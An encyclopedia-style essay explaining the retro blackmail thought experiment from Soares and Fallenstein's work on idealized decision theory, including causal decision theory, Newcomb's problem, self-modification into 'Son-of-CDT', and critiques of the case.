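# The Retro Blackmail Problem in Decision Theory

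## Causal decision theory and blackmail by a predictor

Retro blackmail is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. A blackmailer uses an artificial agent's original program to predict whether the agent would pay. The agent could rewrite itself to refuse, but it will not do so if it follows causal decision theory, the standard academic theory. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein (2014) devised the case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* to show that an intelligent machine that starts with a faulty way of making decisions would not necessarily repair it.

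### Where the case comes from

Soares and Fallenstein wrote the report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Soares (2014) had presented some of its argument a few months earlier in *Why Ain't You Rich?*, a talk at Purdue University on 18 September. He asked whether there is a formal theory of rationality that people would want a superintelligence to use. The title is an old taunt against theories whose followers reliably end up poorer, and in announcing the talk MIRI pointed to "many games where modern decision theories lose systematically". The talk probably already included the idea behind retro blackmail. A commenter on Soares's blog post *Newcomblike problems are the norm* praised a lecture, presumably this one, and asked about an adversary who can "go back in time" by simulating an earlier stage of an agent.

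The report followed on 16 December 2014 as MIRI's technical report 2014-7. MIRI's release notice, *New report* (2014), places it second in a series of six setting out the institute's research agenda. On 7 July 2015 Soares and Fallenstein posted the version that most readers now use on arXiv, and MIRI's old link to the report leads there. The only change to the abstract was from "strategy selection" to "policy selection". There is no sign that the retro blackmail case itself changed. A LessWrong discussion, *Why isn't the following decision theory optimal?*, quotes it in exactly the words of the 2015 text, but the quotation is undated and could come from either version.

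*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) is a shorter paper from a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Berlin that same July. It demonstrates a decision procedure that searches for mathematical proofs, using the prisoner's dilemma as its example. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. The shorter paper has no blackmail cases, but the longer text applies the same procedure to retro blackmail.

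### Expected utility and the causal counterfactual

Most decision theories start from expected utility. Give every possible outcome a number, its utility, for how much the agent wants it. Multiply each number by the probability that the outcome comes about if the agent performs a certain act, and add up the products. The best act is the one with the highest total. (In the blackmail cases utility is just money.)

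The hard part is defining "if the agent performs a certain act". Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a deterministic program in a deterministic environment. The program will output only one of its available acts, so a decision theory has to specify what the world would have been like if it had output one of the others. Decision theories differ largely in how they construct this hypothetical world.

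Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. To make this precise, Soares and Fallenstein borrow the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. These are diagrams in which each node stands for some feature of the world and arrows run from causes to effects. One node represents the agent's act. To evaluate an act *a*:

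1. Cut every arrow that leads into the act's node, so that its usual causes no longer determine it.
2. Set the node to *a*.
3. Follow the arrows that lead out of the node, updating whatever lies downstream.
4. Work out the expected utility of the result.

The imagined world that comes out of steps 1 to 3 is the causal counterfactual: the act differs, its effects differ with it, and everything else stays as it was. If do(*a*) stands for the cutting and setting, and *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, the quantity to maximize is

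EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) × U(*o*).

Soares gives a small worked example in the blog essay *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*. A fortune teller reads palms, and the people she gives good fortunes tend to have good lives. For $10, a surgeon will alter a palm so that she is certain to read a good fortune in it. Suppose that a good destiny is worth $100, a bad one is worth $10, and the two are equally likely. Setting the act to "surgery" does not change the destiny, so the agent ends up with $90 or $0, an average of $45. Setting it to "no surgery" gives $100 or $10, an average of $55, so the agent should keep its $10. Someone who relied on the correlation between palms and lives might have paid for the surgery. CDT avoids that mistake because destiny is not causally downstream of the surgery, so step 3 does not change it.

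This definition requires a graph in which the agent's act is a single node. An artificial agent's act is the product of a great many transistors, and nobody has a general method for drawing such a graph. Soares and Fallenstein consider this a defect of CDT in its own right. Their blackmail cases don't depend on it, because each starts with a sensible graph already drawn.

### Newcomb's problem

Considering only the effects of an act seems more questionable in Newcomb's problem. A highly reliable predictor sets out two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. The player can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the player chooses, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecasts that the player will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it forecasts that the player will take both.

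Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, state the causal argument for taking both boxes: the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, the player cannot now change its contents, and in either case taking both boxes brings about a better outcome. Because the choice does not cause the forecast, the causal counterfactual holds the contents of the opaque box fixed. If *p* is the player's probability that the opaque box is full, one box is worth $1,000,000*p* and two boxes are worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is.

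But players who reason this way and take both boxes mostly get $1,000, while players who take one box mostly get $1,000,000. If the predictor is right with probability *r* about both kinds of player, one-boxers average $1,000,000*r* and two-boxers average $1,000,000(1 − *r*) + $1,000, so one-boxers do better on average whenever *r* exceeds 0.5005.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* calls problems with this structure "Newcomblike", meaning that a decision can correlate with events outside the agent without physically causing them. Many causal theorists don't think the two-boxer's poverty is an objection to their theory. In their view, the predictor has decided to reward irrational people, and a rational person can only regret it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz calls it standard lore that in some situations it would be better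 to be irrational, and his first example is blackmail.

### Evidential blackmail, later XOR blackmail

An obvious alternative to CDT is evidential decision theory (EDT), which uses ordinary conditional probabilities instead of cutting causal links. It ranks an act by how good the world is expected to be, given that the agent performs it. An EDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Soares and Fallenstein also reject EDT. They do so with a separate blackmail case, which is easy to confuse with the ones used against CDT.

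In evidential blackmail, an artificial agent that plays the stock market sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in. The scandal would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends a message asking for $100 million in only two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. In the message, the researcher explains all this but doesn't reveal which case is true.

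An EDT agent that receives the message pays, because conditional on paying there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while conditional on refusing there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. A CDT agent refuses, because paying has no effect on whether the scandal happened. An agent that would pay loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, an average of $100.2 million. An agent that would refuse loses money only when there is a scandal, an average of $0.6 million.

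Later writers call this case XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exclusive or", because the researcher writes when either there is a scandal or the agent will pay, but not both. It is an odd sort of blackmail, since the researcher neither makes a threat nor causes the scandal. CDT handles the case well, so it doesn't support the objection to CDT based on retro blackmail.

### Counterfactual blackmail

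To make that complaint, Soares and Fallenstein needed a blackmailer whose threat is real. Counterfactual blackmail is the simpler of their two cases against CDT, and it does not involve self-modification. Essentially the same problem appears as "mechanical blackmail" in later work on functional decision theory, a rival to CDT that Soares developed with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

The agent is again a wealthy stock-market program, and the researcher is again honest and can perfectly predict any agent whose source code the researcher has. The researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day. The only way to stop it from activating is for the agent to wire the researcher $100 million within 24 hours. If the researcher releases the virus, they send the agent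 proof of the release and a demand for the money. But the researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay.

That last condition makes sense from the researcher's side. A release brings in $100 million if the agent pays and costs at least $150 million if it doesn't. Even a risk-neutral researcher would need a forecast that puts the chance of payment above 60%, and a risk-averse one would want it a good deal higher.

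The agent's possible results are these:

| | Agent pays if asked | Agent refuses if asked |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher releases the virus | loses $100 million | loses $150 million or more |
| Researcher holds it back | loses nothing | loses nothing |

When the message arrives, the virus has already been released, so a CDT agent treats the release as fixed and compares only the two entries in the top row. Paying saves at least $50 million, so the agent pays. The researcher has read the agent's code and can follow this reasoning, and therefore releases the virus.

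If an agent's code leads it to refuse, the researcher foresees this and holds the virus back, so the agent loses nothing. With a perfect predictor, only two of the four entries can occur, the top left for an agent that pays and the bottom right for one that refuses. The CDT agent pays to avoid losing $150 million, but no agent facing a perfect predictor suffers that loss.

An imperfect predictor weakens the argument but doesn't overturn it. Suppose the researcher blackmails payers with probability *q* and mistakenly blackmails refusers with probability *e*, and the virus does exactly $150 million in damage. On average, payers lose $100 million × *q* and refusers lose $150 million × *e*, so refusing is the better disposition as long as *e* is less than two thirds of *q*. If the researcher blackmails only when quite sure of payment, *e* should be well below that limit. It might not be if the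 researcher is reckless, and if the researcher releases the virus regardless of the prediction, being disposed to refuse costs an extra $50 million each time.

### Policies and precommitment

A CDT agent pays if it chooses after the virus is out, but if it can decide how to respond to a demand before the researcher has taken its code, it decides to refuse. The early decision becomes part of the code, which the researcher later reads to predict whether the agent would pay, and that prediction determines whether the researcher releases the virus. Because the decision causally affects the release, the causal counterfactual now includes the researcher's response. The agent loses $100 million if it decides to pay and nothing if it decides to refuse. A CDT agent that expected to meet this researcher would therefore bind itself to refuse. It would even pay for the chance to do so, up to $100 million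 if it was certain that it would otherwise become a victim.

Binding oneself in advance like this is called precommitment, and hardly anyone disputes its value. The philosopher Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to taking one box before Newcomb's predictor makes the forecast should do so. Committing, in Schwarz's strong sense, effectively turns one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan and no longer decides anything. A defender of CDT can therefore consistently say that it was rational to bind oneself against counterfactual blackmail while there was time, and that it is rational for an agent that failed to do so to pay.

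Soares and Fallenstein think an agent shouldn't need the binding. They distinguish between choosing an act and choosing a policy, a rule that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. "Refuse if the virus is out" is part of a policy. An agent that selects policies picks the rule that would serve it best across all possible observations, then follows that rule for what it actually observes. In counterfactual blackmail the best rule is to refuse, so the agent refuses even when it has proof that the virus is out. In many problems the two methods lead to the same act, because the best policy is often to take the best act given what one has seen. When they differ, the policy-selecting agent does better on average, since it can always choose a policy with the same acts an act-by-act chooser would have taken.

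It looks strange to see the virus and then act as though it might not be there. Soares and Fallenstein answer that the researcher made the forecast by reasoning about what the agent does on seeing the virus. In a sense, the agent behaves as if it can't tell whether it is seeing the real virus or is only part of the forecast. A causal theorist needn't accept this, because an agent that has received the message knows which situation it is in, and refusing then costs it $50 million or more. The two sides disagree about whether a theory of rational choice should evaluate the act at the moment of choice or the rule that produces it.

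## What a causal agent would change about itself

Soares and Fallenstein raise an objection to their own research. If a CDT agent would bind itself against blackmail whenever it had the chance, perhaps its designers don't need to settle which decision theory is right. They could build a capable CDT agent, let it rewrite its own code, and trust it to fix whatever makes it lose. The argument is that choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem, so an agent that solves problems well should solve this one well too.

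They concede that an intelligent system generally has reason to improve how it decides, and that a self-modifying CDT agent would get rid of much of the behavior that loses it money. But they deny that these changes would produce a satisfactory decision procedure. Their argument concerns an idealized CDT agent, which knows everything about its world and works out the expected utility of every act. No real machine could do that, but flaws in the ideal still matter because a real machine built on causal reasoning would approximate it.

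### Two chances to rewrite

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player cares only about its own score. Events run as follows:

1. At t = 1 the agent can rewrite itself.
2. At t = 2 someone copies it.
3. At t = 3 the agent and the copy can each rewrite themselves.
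4. At t = 4 they play each other once.

If nobody rewrites anything, the CDT agent at t = 4 treats the copy's move as fixed and assigns some probability *p* to the copy cooperating. Cooperating is worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, so the agent defects. The copy runs the same code, so it defects too, and each gets 1.

At t = 1 the agent can foresee this. There is still only one program, and both players will run it, so rewriting it causally affects both moves. The agent will get 2 if it rewrites itself to cooperate and 1 if it doesn't. CDT therefore recommends that the agent stop following CDT. (This assumes that the program can't tell which player is the original. If it could, an agent that cared only about the original would write "defect if you are the original, cooperate if you are the copy" and get 3.) The rewrite also has to cover t = 3, because an agent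 that changed its move in the game but still judged rewrites by CDT would change the move back at the next opportunity.

Now suppose the agent lets t = 1 go by. At t = 3 there are two programs, and rewriting one has no causal effect on the other. If *q* is the probability that the other player will end up cooperating, CDT compares these values:

| | Rewrite to cooperate | Keep CDT |
|---|---|---|
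| At t = 1, before the copying | 2 | 1 |
| At t = 3, after the copying | 2*q* | 2*q* + 1 |

Keeping CDT is worth 1 more at t = 3 whatever *q* is, so both players keep it, and both get 1.

Soares and Fallenstein object that this calculation neglects the logical fact that if one player rewrites itself, so will the other. A causal theorist would reply that the agent can know this and still regard the match as evidence about the other player, not as an effect of its own rewrite.

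Arbital has an example of this reversal in Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor arrives, a CDT agent might pay $100 for an assistant to stand nearby and threaten to shoot the agent unless it leaves the $1,000 box behind. If the agent later gets an unexpected chance to send the assistant away, it will pay another $100 to do so, even if it believes the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. It then finishes with $800, while an agent that took both boxes and never hired anyone would have had $1,000.

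### The optimization target

Between t = 1 and t = 3 the agent's preferences don't change: it still wants a high score in the same game. It also needn't have learned anything it didn't already expect. Yet CDT gives opposite recommendations at the two times. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that preferences and the instruction to maximize expected utility don't by themselves determine which act is best. The best act also depends on how the agent constructs its counterfactuals. They call the preferences and this method of constructing counterfactuals, taken together, the agent's optimization target.

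What a CDT agent maximizes changes over time. At t = 1 it maximizes its utility according to a causal counterfactual constructed at t = 1, in which its choice affects both players. At t = 3 it maximizes the same utility according to a counterfactual constructed at t = 3, in which its choice affects only one. Judged from t = 1, the later agent will be maximizing the wrong thing, so CDT recommends preventing this, much as an agent would guard against someone tampering with its preferences. Paying to precommit against an ordinary blackmailer is one example.

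Philosophers call such a theory unstable under reflection, or not self-recommending. Soares and Fallenstein think EDT has a similar problem. It is less clear how much this instability counts against a theory. Arbital likens the CDT agent to people who pay $1 to throw a switch and then another $1 to throw it back, which behavioral economists treat as a sign of irrationality. But it also acknowledges that stability is easy to achieve. The rule "always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet" recommends itself over CDT, since "alphabetical" comes before "causal". So the fact that a theory recommends itself is not a strong argument for it, and a causal theorist can accept a theory that doesn't by treating "what should I do?" and "what should I turn myself into?" as separate questions.

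### What CDT recommends becoming

The delegation objection depends on the second of those questions, because CDT's flaws wouldn't matter if a CDT agent would turn itself into something good. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that, at time *t*, CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself to always do whatever would have been best according to the causal counterfactual constructed at *t*. The new agent acts as if it were still at *t* and planning ahead. It scores well in every Newcomblike problem that begins after *t*, but does as poorly as unmodified CDT in those that began before *t*.

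A problem "begins", in this sense, when the predictor's information leaves the agent, which may be long before the prediction. In Arbital's illustration, the agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7 a.m., and Newcomb's predictor makes its forecast at 9. The 7 a.m. agent wants its later self to take one box if the forecast is based on a brain scan from 8 a.m., but both boxes if the scan is from 6 a.m. The predictor is no worse informed with the earlier scan, since it can work out how the agent will rewrite itself. The cases differ only because the rewrite causally affects the 8 a.m. scan and not the 6 a.m. one. The rewritten agent likewise cooperates with a copy made after 7 and defects against one made at 6, although the earlier copy rewrites itself at 7 in the same way.

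Many people find this hard to believe at first, and an exchange on the forum LessWrong shows why. Suppose the predictor reads the agent's code at 6:59, a minute before the rewrite. One participant argued that the predictor would know the agent was about to become a one-boxer and would fill the opaque box. On this argument, the agent would have no reason to add a clause telling its later self to take both boxes if the prediction was made before 7:00.

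The other participant answered that the agent has a $1,000 motive to write the clause. At 7:00 the predictor has already seen the code, so a CDT agent treats the prediction as settled. As in Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes then looks $1,000 better, so the agent writes the clause. The predictor foresaw this at 6:59 and left the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000, whereas an agent that was going to leave the clause out would have received $1,000,000. An agent that took this into account at 7:00 would no longer be reasoning causally, and would have taken one box to begin with.

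The doubter eventually traced the disagreement to whether a rewriting agent chooses a general algorithm or its successor's decisions case by case, and this does affect the result. Suppose the agent can only keep CDT or adopt an algorithm that always takes one box, and that a fraction *f* of the perfect predictors it will meet read its code after 7:00. By CDT's own accounting, the one-boxing algorithm gains $999,000 with those predictors and loses $1,000 with the others, so it is worth adopting if *f* exceeds one in a thousand. A CDT agent with such limited options could therefore end up with the better theory. But if it can also adopt the algorithm with the clause, CDT favors that one, because it earns $1,000 more than always one-boxing whenever the predictor read the code before 7:00. Soares and Fallenstein let their agent adopt any procedure, including the algorithm with the clause.

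### Son-of-CDT

The decision procedure that a CDT agent would choose to turn itself into is called Son-of-CDT. Arbital describes it as a hybrid with a cutoff time of 7 a.m. It follows CDT for correlations formed before then and logical decision theory for those formed after. Logical decision theory is a family of theories, including FDT, in which an agent decides as though choosing the output of its algorithm.

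The cutoff stays fixed as the agent keeps improving itself. Arbital's *Son of CDT* explains that if the new agent creates further agents, they all inherit the same cutoff. Each of them cares whether a predictor's knowledge of it is causally downstream of the moment the original CDT agent first wrote code. Later generations therefore have no more reason than the first to repair the flaw.

A LessWrong commenter disputed this description by imagining a CDT agent that wants only to produce paperclips and can keep control, hand it to the hybrid, or hand it to a fully logical successor. The commenter argued that the fully logical successor would win more resources in problems whose correlations predate the handover, and would turn them into more paperclips. The commenter concluded that the CDT agent would choose this successor, because only that choice would lead to the extra paperclips.

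The reply was that this is true only in a sense of "bring about" that CDT doesn't use. A CDT agent picks the act that would lead to the most paperclips if past predictions were unconnected to later events. By that measure, a fully logical successor gains nothing from an old prediction and gives up $1,000 each time it leaves the small box. The commenter then recognized an unstated assumption that launching a successor would force the predictor to update its forecast. If the predictor updates, the relevant correlation forms after the handover, and the hybrid takes one box too.

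The commenter also suggested that a CDT agent might refuse to bind itself over old correlations but still build a successor that ignored the cutoff. This doesn't help either, because rewriting oneself is one way of building a successor, and CDT doesn't care whether an act takes place inside or outside the agent.

The reply seems right on the commenter's main point. CDT still recommends the hybrid only when problems reward agents solely for their choices. If a CDT agent expected someone to pay it well for making decisions alphabetically, it might turn itself into an agent that does so. Michael Cohen, who shared most of MIRI's other views, went further, saying that Son-of-CDT "could be literally anything", depending on which adversaries the agent expects. Yudkowsky held that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm on which CDT agents should largely converge.

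### Would it matter for an aligned system?

Those two remarks come from a 2018 discussion. Yudkowsky had observed that CDT evolves into the "weirder system" Son-of-CDT rather than FDT, and that decision theory is therefore like an AI's goals, in that self-improvement won't necessarily supply the parts its designers want. Cohen asked why anyone expected a superintelligent causal decision theorist to fail, and put the chance of a good outcome above 99% if its goals matched ours. Cohen expected that the agent would no longer use CDT by the time it mattered, and was willing to trust whatever it had ceded power to.

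Yudkowsky thought a CDT agent might be good enough for a first, limited task if it considered only a narrow range of things and couldn't freely modify itself. Outside those limits, he expected a logical agent to take nearly everything from it. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of $10 and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A logical agent predictably refuses less than $9.99. The CDT agent treats that policy as a fixed fact about the world, so it offers $9.99 and keeps a cent. It also treats the logical agent's policy toward its successors as fixed, so it builds successors that pay.

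This claim is much bolder than anything in the copying example. A hybrid successor should refuse to give in to a rival that bases its policy on the successor's own code. It gives in only if the rival worked from the code of its CDT ancestor, which requires the rival to know who that ancestor was. Linda Linsefors pointed out that a successor could hide its history. Cohen asked which agents would count as successors, since almost anything a CDT agent does affects which agents exist later. Some humans have been causal decision theorists, so a rival that punished every agent with a CDT background might punish everyone. Cohen added that the first superintelligence might secure its position before any rival existed. These points cast doubt on how often the flaw in the hybrid's reasoning about old correlations would cause large losses, but they don't remove the flaw.

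In a more recent LessWrong thread, one participant reasoned that CDT agents and EDT agents would rewrite themselves into different things, and that intelligent beings therefore needn't converge on one decision theory any more than on one set of values. Another accepted that convergence would be incomplete but expected a good deal of it. Wei Dai, who originated the updateless theory that Soares and Fallenstein favor, would ideally have an AI treat decision theory as a philosophical question instead of using its current theory to choose a rewrite. That would avoid the trap at 7:00, since an agent can study an argument for one-boxing without first putting it to a causal test. Dai worries that the AI would do the philosophy badly and go wrong in subtler ways than settling on Son-of-CDT.

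Soares and Fallenstein had considered a similar fallback, in which the system works out which decision theory humans would have wanted given more time to think. Its designers would still have to trust it to make that one decision well, and Soares and Fallenstein weren't sure anyone yet understood decision theory well enough even for that.

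## The retro blackmail problem, premise by premise

A CDT agent that rewrites itself into Son-of-CDT stays vulnerable to anyone whose knowledge of it predates the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein changed two things in counterfactual blackmail to construct a case in which this vulnerability costs the agent money. The researcher now works from the agent's original source code, and the agent can rewrite itself before the researcher decides anything.

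### The order of events

1. The researcher obtains the original source code, meaning the agent's program as it stood before any self-modification.
2. The agent, which knows the whole situation, may apply a patch that would make it refuse every retro-blackmailer.
3. The researcher, who knows the agent has this chance, predicts from the original code whether the agent would pay, and then releases the virus or holds it back.
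4. If the virus is out, the agent either pays $100 million or refuses. If it refuses, the virus costs the agent and the researcher $150 million each.

As in counterfactual blackmail, a risk-averse researcher releases the virus only if the chance of payment is well above the break-even point of 60%. An unpatched CDT agent pays once the virus is out and a patched one refuses, so the researcher mainly needs to know what the agent will do at step 2.

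### The loss table and the $49 million

Predicting step 2 from the original code amounts to working out what a copy of the agent, started from that code, would do when offered the patch. The agent's loss depends on its own choice and on the copy's. In millions of dollars:

| | Copy applies the patch | Copy leaves it off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent applies the patch | 0 | 150 |
| Agent leaves it off | 0 | 100 |

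If the copy applies the patch, the researcher expects a refusal and doesn't release the virus, so the agent loses nothing whether or not it applied the patch. If the copy doesn't apply the patch, the researcher releases the virus. An unpatched agent then pays $100 million, while a patched one refuses and loses $150 million.

CDT holds the copy's choice fixed, so it compares entries within a column. In the left column the patch makes no difference, and in the right column it costs $50 million. The patch can therefore hurt the agent but can't help it. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the copy leaves the patch off. The agent loses an average of 150*p* million dollars if it patches and 100*p* million if it doesn't, so it would pay up to 50*p* million to avoid the patch.

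This explains why the agent might pay $49 million to prevent the patch, a figure Soares and Fallenstein give in a footnote without deriving it. If *p* is 1, the agent would be indifferent between paying $50 million and accepting the patch. If it pays $49 million, it expects to lose $149 million in total, compared with $150 million with the patch, so $49 million is the most it would willingly pay in whole millions.

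They add that *p* could consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph. An agent that is certain the copy will decline has a reason to decline, and the copy runs the same code, so it declines too and the belief is true. The opposite certainty can also be consistent. If *p* is 0, patching costs nothing, so an agent that settles ties in favor of patching would patch, as would its copy. But the slightest doubt about the copy would make the agent decline.

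Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that supports a different argument, in which the copy weighs the same question as the agent and comes to the same conclusion. Either both apply the patch and the agent loses nothing, or neither does and the agent loses $100 million, so the agent applies the patch. A CDT agent can accept everything in the table, and can even be sure that the copy's choice will match its own, but it still won't compare the top left entry with the bottom right one, because its choice doesn't cause the move from one column to the other.

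### Why patching early doesn't help

Against counterfactual blackmail, a CDT agent would bind itself if it got the chance before the researcher took its code. Soares and Fallenstein say that in retro blackmail the agent would decline the patch even then. The researcher is going to obtain the agent's *original* code, which nothing the agent does now can change. Even if the agent rewrites itself every day for years, anyone who opens a saved copy of the first version will still find a CDT agent. The original code was fixed before the agent's first act, so only the programmers could have changed it.

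Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a version of Newcomb's problem with the same feature. Their predictor bases its prediction on the player's genes. A commitment made after birth to take one box has no effect on the prediction, so CDT recommends taking both boxes however early the player considers the problem. Only someone who could intervene before the player's birth would have a causal reason to choose one-boxing genes.

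The argument so far relies on four premises: that the researcher looks only at the original code, that the copy's choice is causally independent of the agent's, that the set-up is fair, and that the agent knows it isn't the copy.

### What the researcher looks at

Suppose the researcher also inspected the agent's current code before deciding. Applying the patch would then stop the researcher from deploying the virus. The agent would lose nothing with the patch and $100 million without it, so CDT would recommend applying the patch immediately.

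Patching can be worthwhile even if the inspection isn't certain to succeed. Let *v* be the probability that the researcher would notice the patch and believe in it. If the copy leaves the patch off, patching loses 150(1 − *v*) on average and not patching loses 100. A CDT agent therefore patches if *v* exceeds one third, and it would willingly publish its new code to raise *v*.

The researcher has some control over *v*, so this way out is harder than it looks. If agents expect a blackmailer to check, they patch, and the blackmailer gets nothing. If they expect the blackmailer not to check, CDT agents leave the patch off and pay $100 million each. So a blackmailer who can predict well from old code has a good reason not to look at anything newer, and to make this known. A less skilled one takes a risk by not looking, because an unexpected refusal costs $150 million. The premise is demanding,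 but a capable blackmailer would try to make it true.

### Whether the copy's choice is independent

In the causal graph, arrows run from the original code to both the agent's decision about the patch and the copy's decision, and from the copy's decision to the release of the virus. No arrow runs from the agent's decision to the copy's, so the causal counterfactual leaves the copy's decision unchanged.

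This seems right as a claim about physical causes, and critics of CDT mostly don't dispute it. They question whether the agent may hold the copy's choice fixed just because it doesn't cause that choice. In *Can you control the past?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a prisoner's dilemma between perfect software twins and objects that CDT compares acts by expected utilities that nobody should expect. Likewise, the agent here turns down the patch for fear of a $150 million loss that never occurs when the prediction is perfect, as in counterfactual blackmail.

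A causal theorist can reply that $150 million is still the relevant number. The agent's copy has in fact declined the patch, so patching would cause the larger loss. On this view the agent makes no mistake at step 2 and was unlucky to start with code that attracts blackmailers. This is the usual defense of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and retro blackmail gives someone who accepts it no new reason to abandon it. But the opportunity to self-modify was supposed to make the dispute harmless in practice, and retro blackmail shows that it doesn't.

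### Is it cheating?

An agent that suffers for its original code could object that the problem is unfair. A commenter raised this worry in 2014 when asking Soares about adversaries going "back in time". The commenter recalled a point from Yudkowsky's earlier work, that an agent is stuck if an adversary responds to the algorithm it uses to decide. The commenter believed that MIRI's research on decision-making left such cases out, and called them "cheating" in that sense. The commenter then asked whether it was also cheating to simulate an agent's past self and so keep it from modifying itself.

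The reply, presumably from Soares, was that the adversary doesn't prevent the agent from doing anything. The agent could apply the patch, but it declines because CDT concludes that it is already too late, "even though it isn't". CDT agents can repair the flaws that their own theory recognizes, but this isn't one of them. As for cheating, the answer was "not really". The reply added that problems in which an agent's results depend on how it decides, and not only on what it would do, are a separate issue, and that MIRI's research didn't rule them out entirely.

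Retro blackmail, as Soares and Fallenstein state it, passes that test. The researcher cares whether the agent will pay, not which theory of rationality it follows. If the programmers had given a CDT agent a strong enough distaste for paying blackmailers, its original code would lead it to refuse, and the researcher would leave it alone. The reply mentioned that in practice an adversary could skip the simulation and just check which decision theory the agent uses. This is fair as long as the check is a shortcut to predicting whether the agent will pay. If a researcher instead attacked all CDT agents, even those that would refuse, he would be punishing them for their theory, and their losses would be little evidence of its quality.

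### Whether the agent might be the simulation

The reply also described the researcher as running the agent from its original source up to the moment of blackmail. If the researcher does this in enough detail, the copy deliberates about the patch just as the agent does and believes that it is the agent. So the agent can't be certain that it isn't the copy. If it is the copy, its decision causally affects the researcher, and CDT may recommend the patch after all.

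Several writers have defended one-boxing in Newcomb's problem on these grounds. Cooper and colleagues calculate that for a CDT agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real player, taking one box is worth $499,500 more than taking both.

For retro blackmail, let *s* be the agent's probability that it is the simulation, and suppose that it cares about the real agent's money in either case. We first consider the least favorable case for the patch, in which the other instance, real or simulated, will leave the patch off.

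- If the agent is the simulation, patching makes the researcher hold the virus back, which saves the real agent $100 million.
- If the agent is real, the virus is coming anyway, and patching costs $50 million.

Patching is better when 100*s* > 50(1 − *s*), that is, when *s* is greater than one third. At even odds, it is better by $25 million on average.

This threshold is lower if the agent is less than certain that the other one will leave the patch off. If the other one leaves it off with probability *p*, patching saves 100*p* + 150(1 − *p*) when the agent is the simulation and costs 50*p* when it is real, so patching is better whenever *s* exceeds *p*/3. An agent with *s* above one third therefore patches whatever it expects the other to do. The earlier certainty that both will decline is then no longer self-fulfilling, because an agent that held it would patch.

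The threshold is also one third for an unpatched agent that has just received the demand and expects the other instance to pay. Refusing saves $100 million if the agent is the simulation and costs $50 million if it is real. A CDT agent that thought it was likely enough to be the simulation wouldn't need the patch.

This reasoning is still causal. Cooper and colleagues point out that an agent reasoning this way thinks it controls either the prediction or its own physical choice, but never both. The agent that Soares and Fallenstein prefer treats its decision as determining both.

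#### How large *s* should be

The threshold of one third is much higher than the one in Newcomb's problem, which is 1 in 1,001 because the simulation has a million dollars to gain and the real player has only a thousand to lose. With one simulation and one real agent, one half is a natural value for *s*. But people disagree about how to assign such probabilities in more complicated cases. Cooper and colleagues imagine a predictor that simulates the player half the time and otherwise decides at random whether to fill the box. The player's probability of being the simulation is then one quarter or one third, depending on which of two rival rules the player follows. Both values are far above the threshold in Newcomb's problem, but differences of that size could matter in retro blackmail.

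The agent may also have evidence that it is real. The researcher has only the original code, and would have to give a simulated agent a convincing version of everything the real agent has seen since, perhaps including years of market data. If the simulated agent could tell that it was simulated, the prediction would go wrong. Carlsmith shows this with a simulated Newcomb player who sees writing on the wall saying "you're the sim". This player takes one box, so the predictor fills it, and the real player then takes both. Similarly, a simulated agent that knew it was simulated would apply the patch, which would harm no one, and the researcher would wrongly expect the real agent to refuse. A researcher who relies on simulation therefore has to keep the agent unsure whether it is real, and a CDT agent that is unsure enough will apply the patch.

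#### Predicting without a simulation

The researcher can avoid this by not running the code. They can read the program, see that it follows CDT, and work out on paper that it will decline the patch. This gives them a good prediction without creating anything that deliberates. If the agent knows that the researcher predicts this way, it has little reason to think it might be a simulation. This is probably the biggest gap in the simulation defense, since the retro blackmail case doesn't require a simulation.

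Cooper and colleagues discuss a possible answer, which is that whether an agent should identify with something depends only on how that thing behaves. On this view, since a perfect prediction behaves exactly as the agent does, the agent should allow that it might *be* the prediction, even if the prediction is only a thought in the predictor's mind. They work out beliefs of this kind under which CDT always allows the policy that is best in advance, provided that the prediction varies smoothly with the agent's action probabilities.

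The researcher in retro blackmail may not meet that condition. Suppose the researcher calculates from the code how likely the agent is to patch, and releases the virus only if the chance of payment is above some fixed level, so that the decision changes abruptly at that level. An agent that is sure not to patch could become slightly more likely to patch without changing the researcher's decision, so identifying with the prediction gives it no reason to do so. Cooper and colleagues prove that when such jumps can occur, no reasonable theory of this kind always makes the best policy acceptable to CDT.

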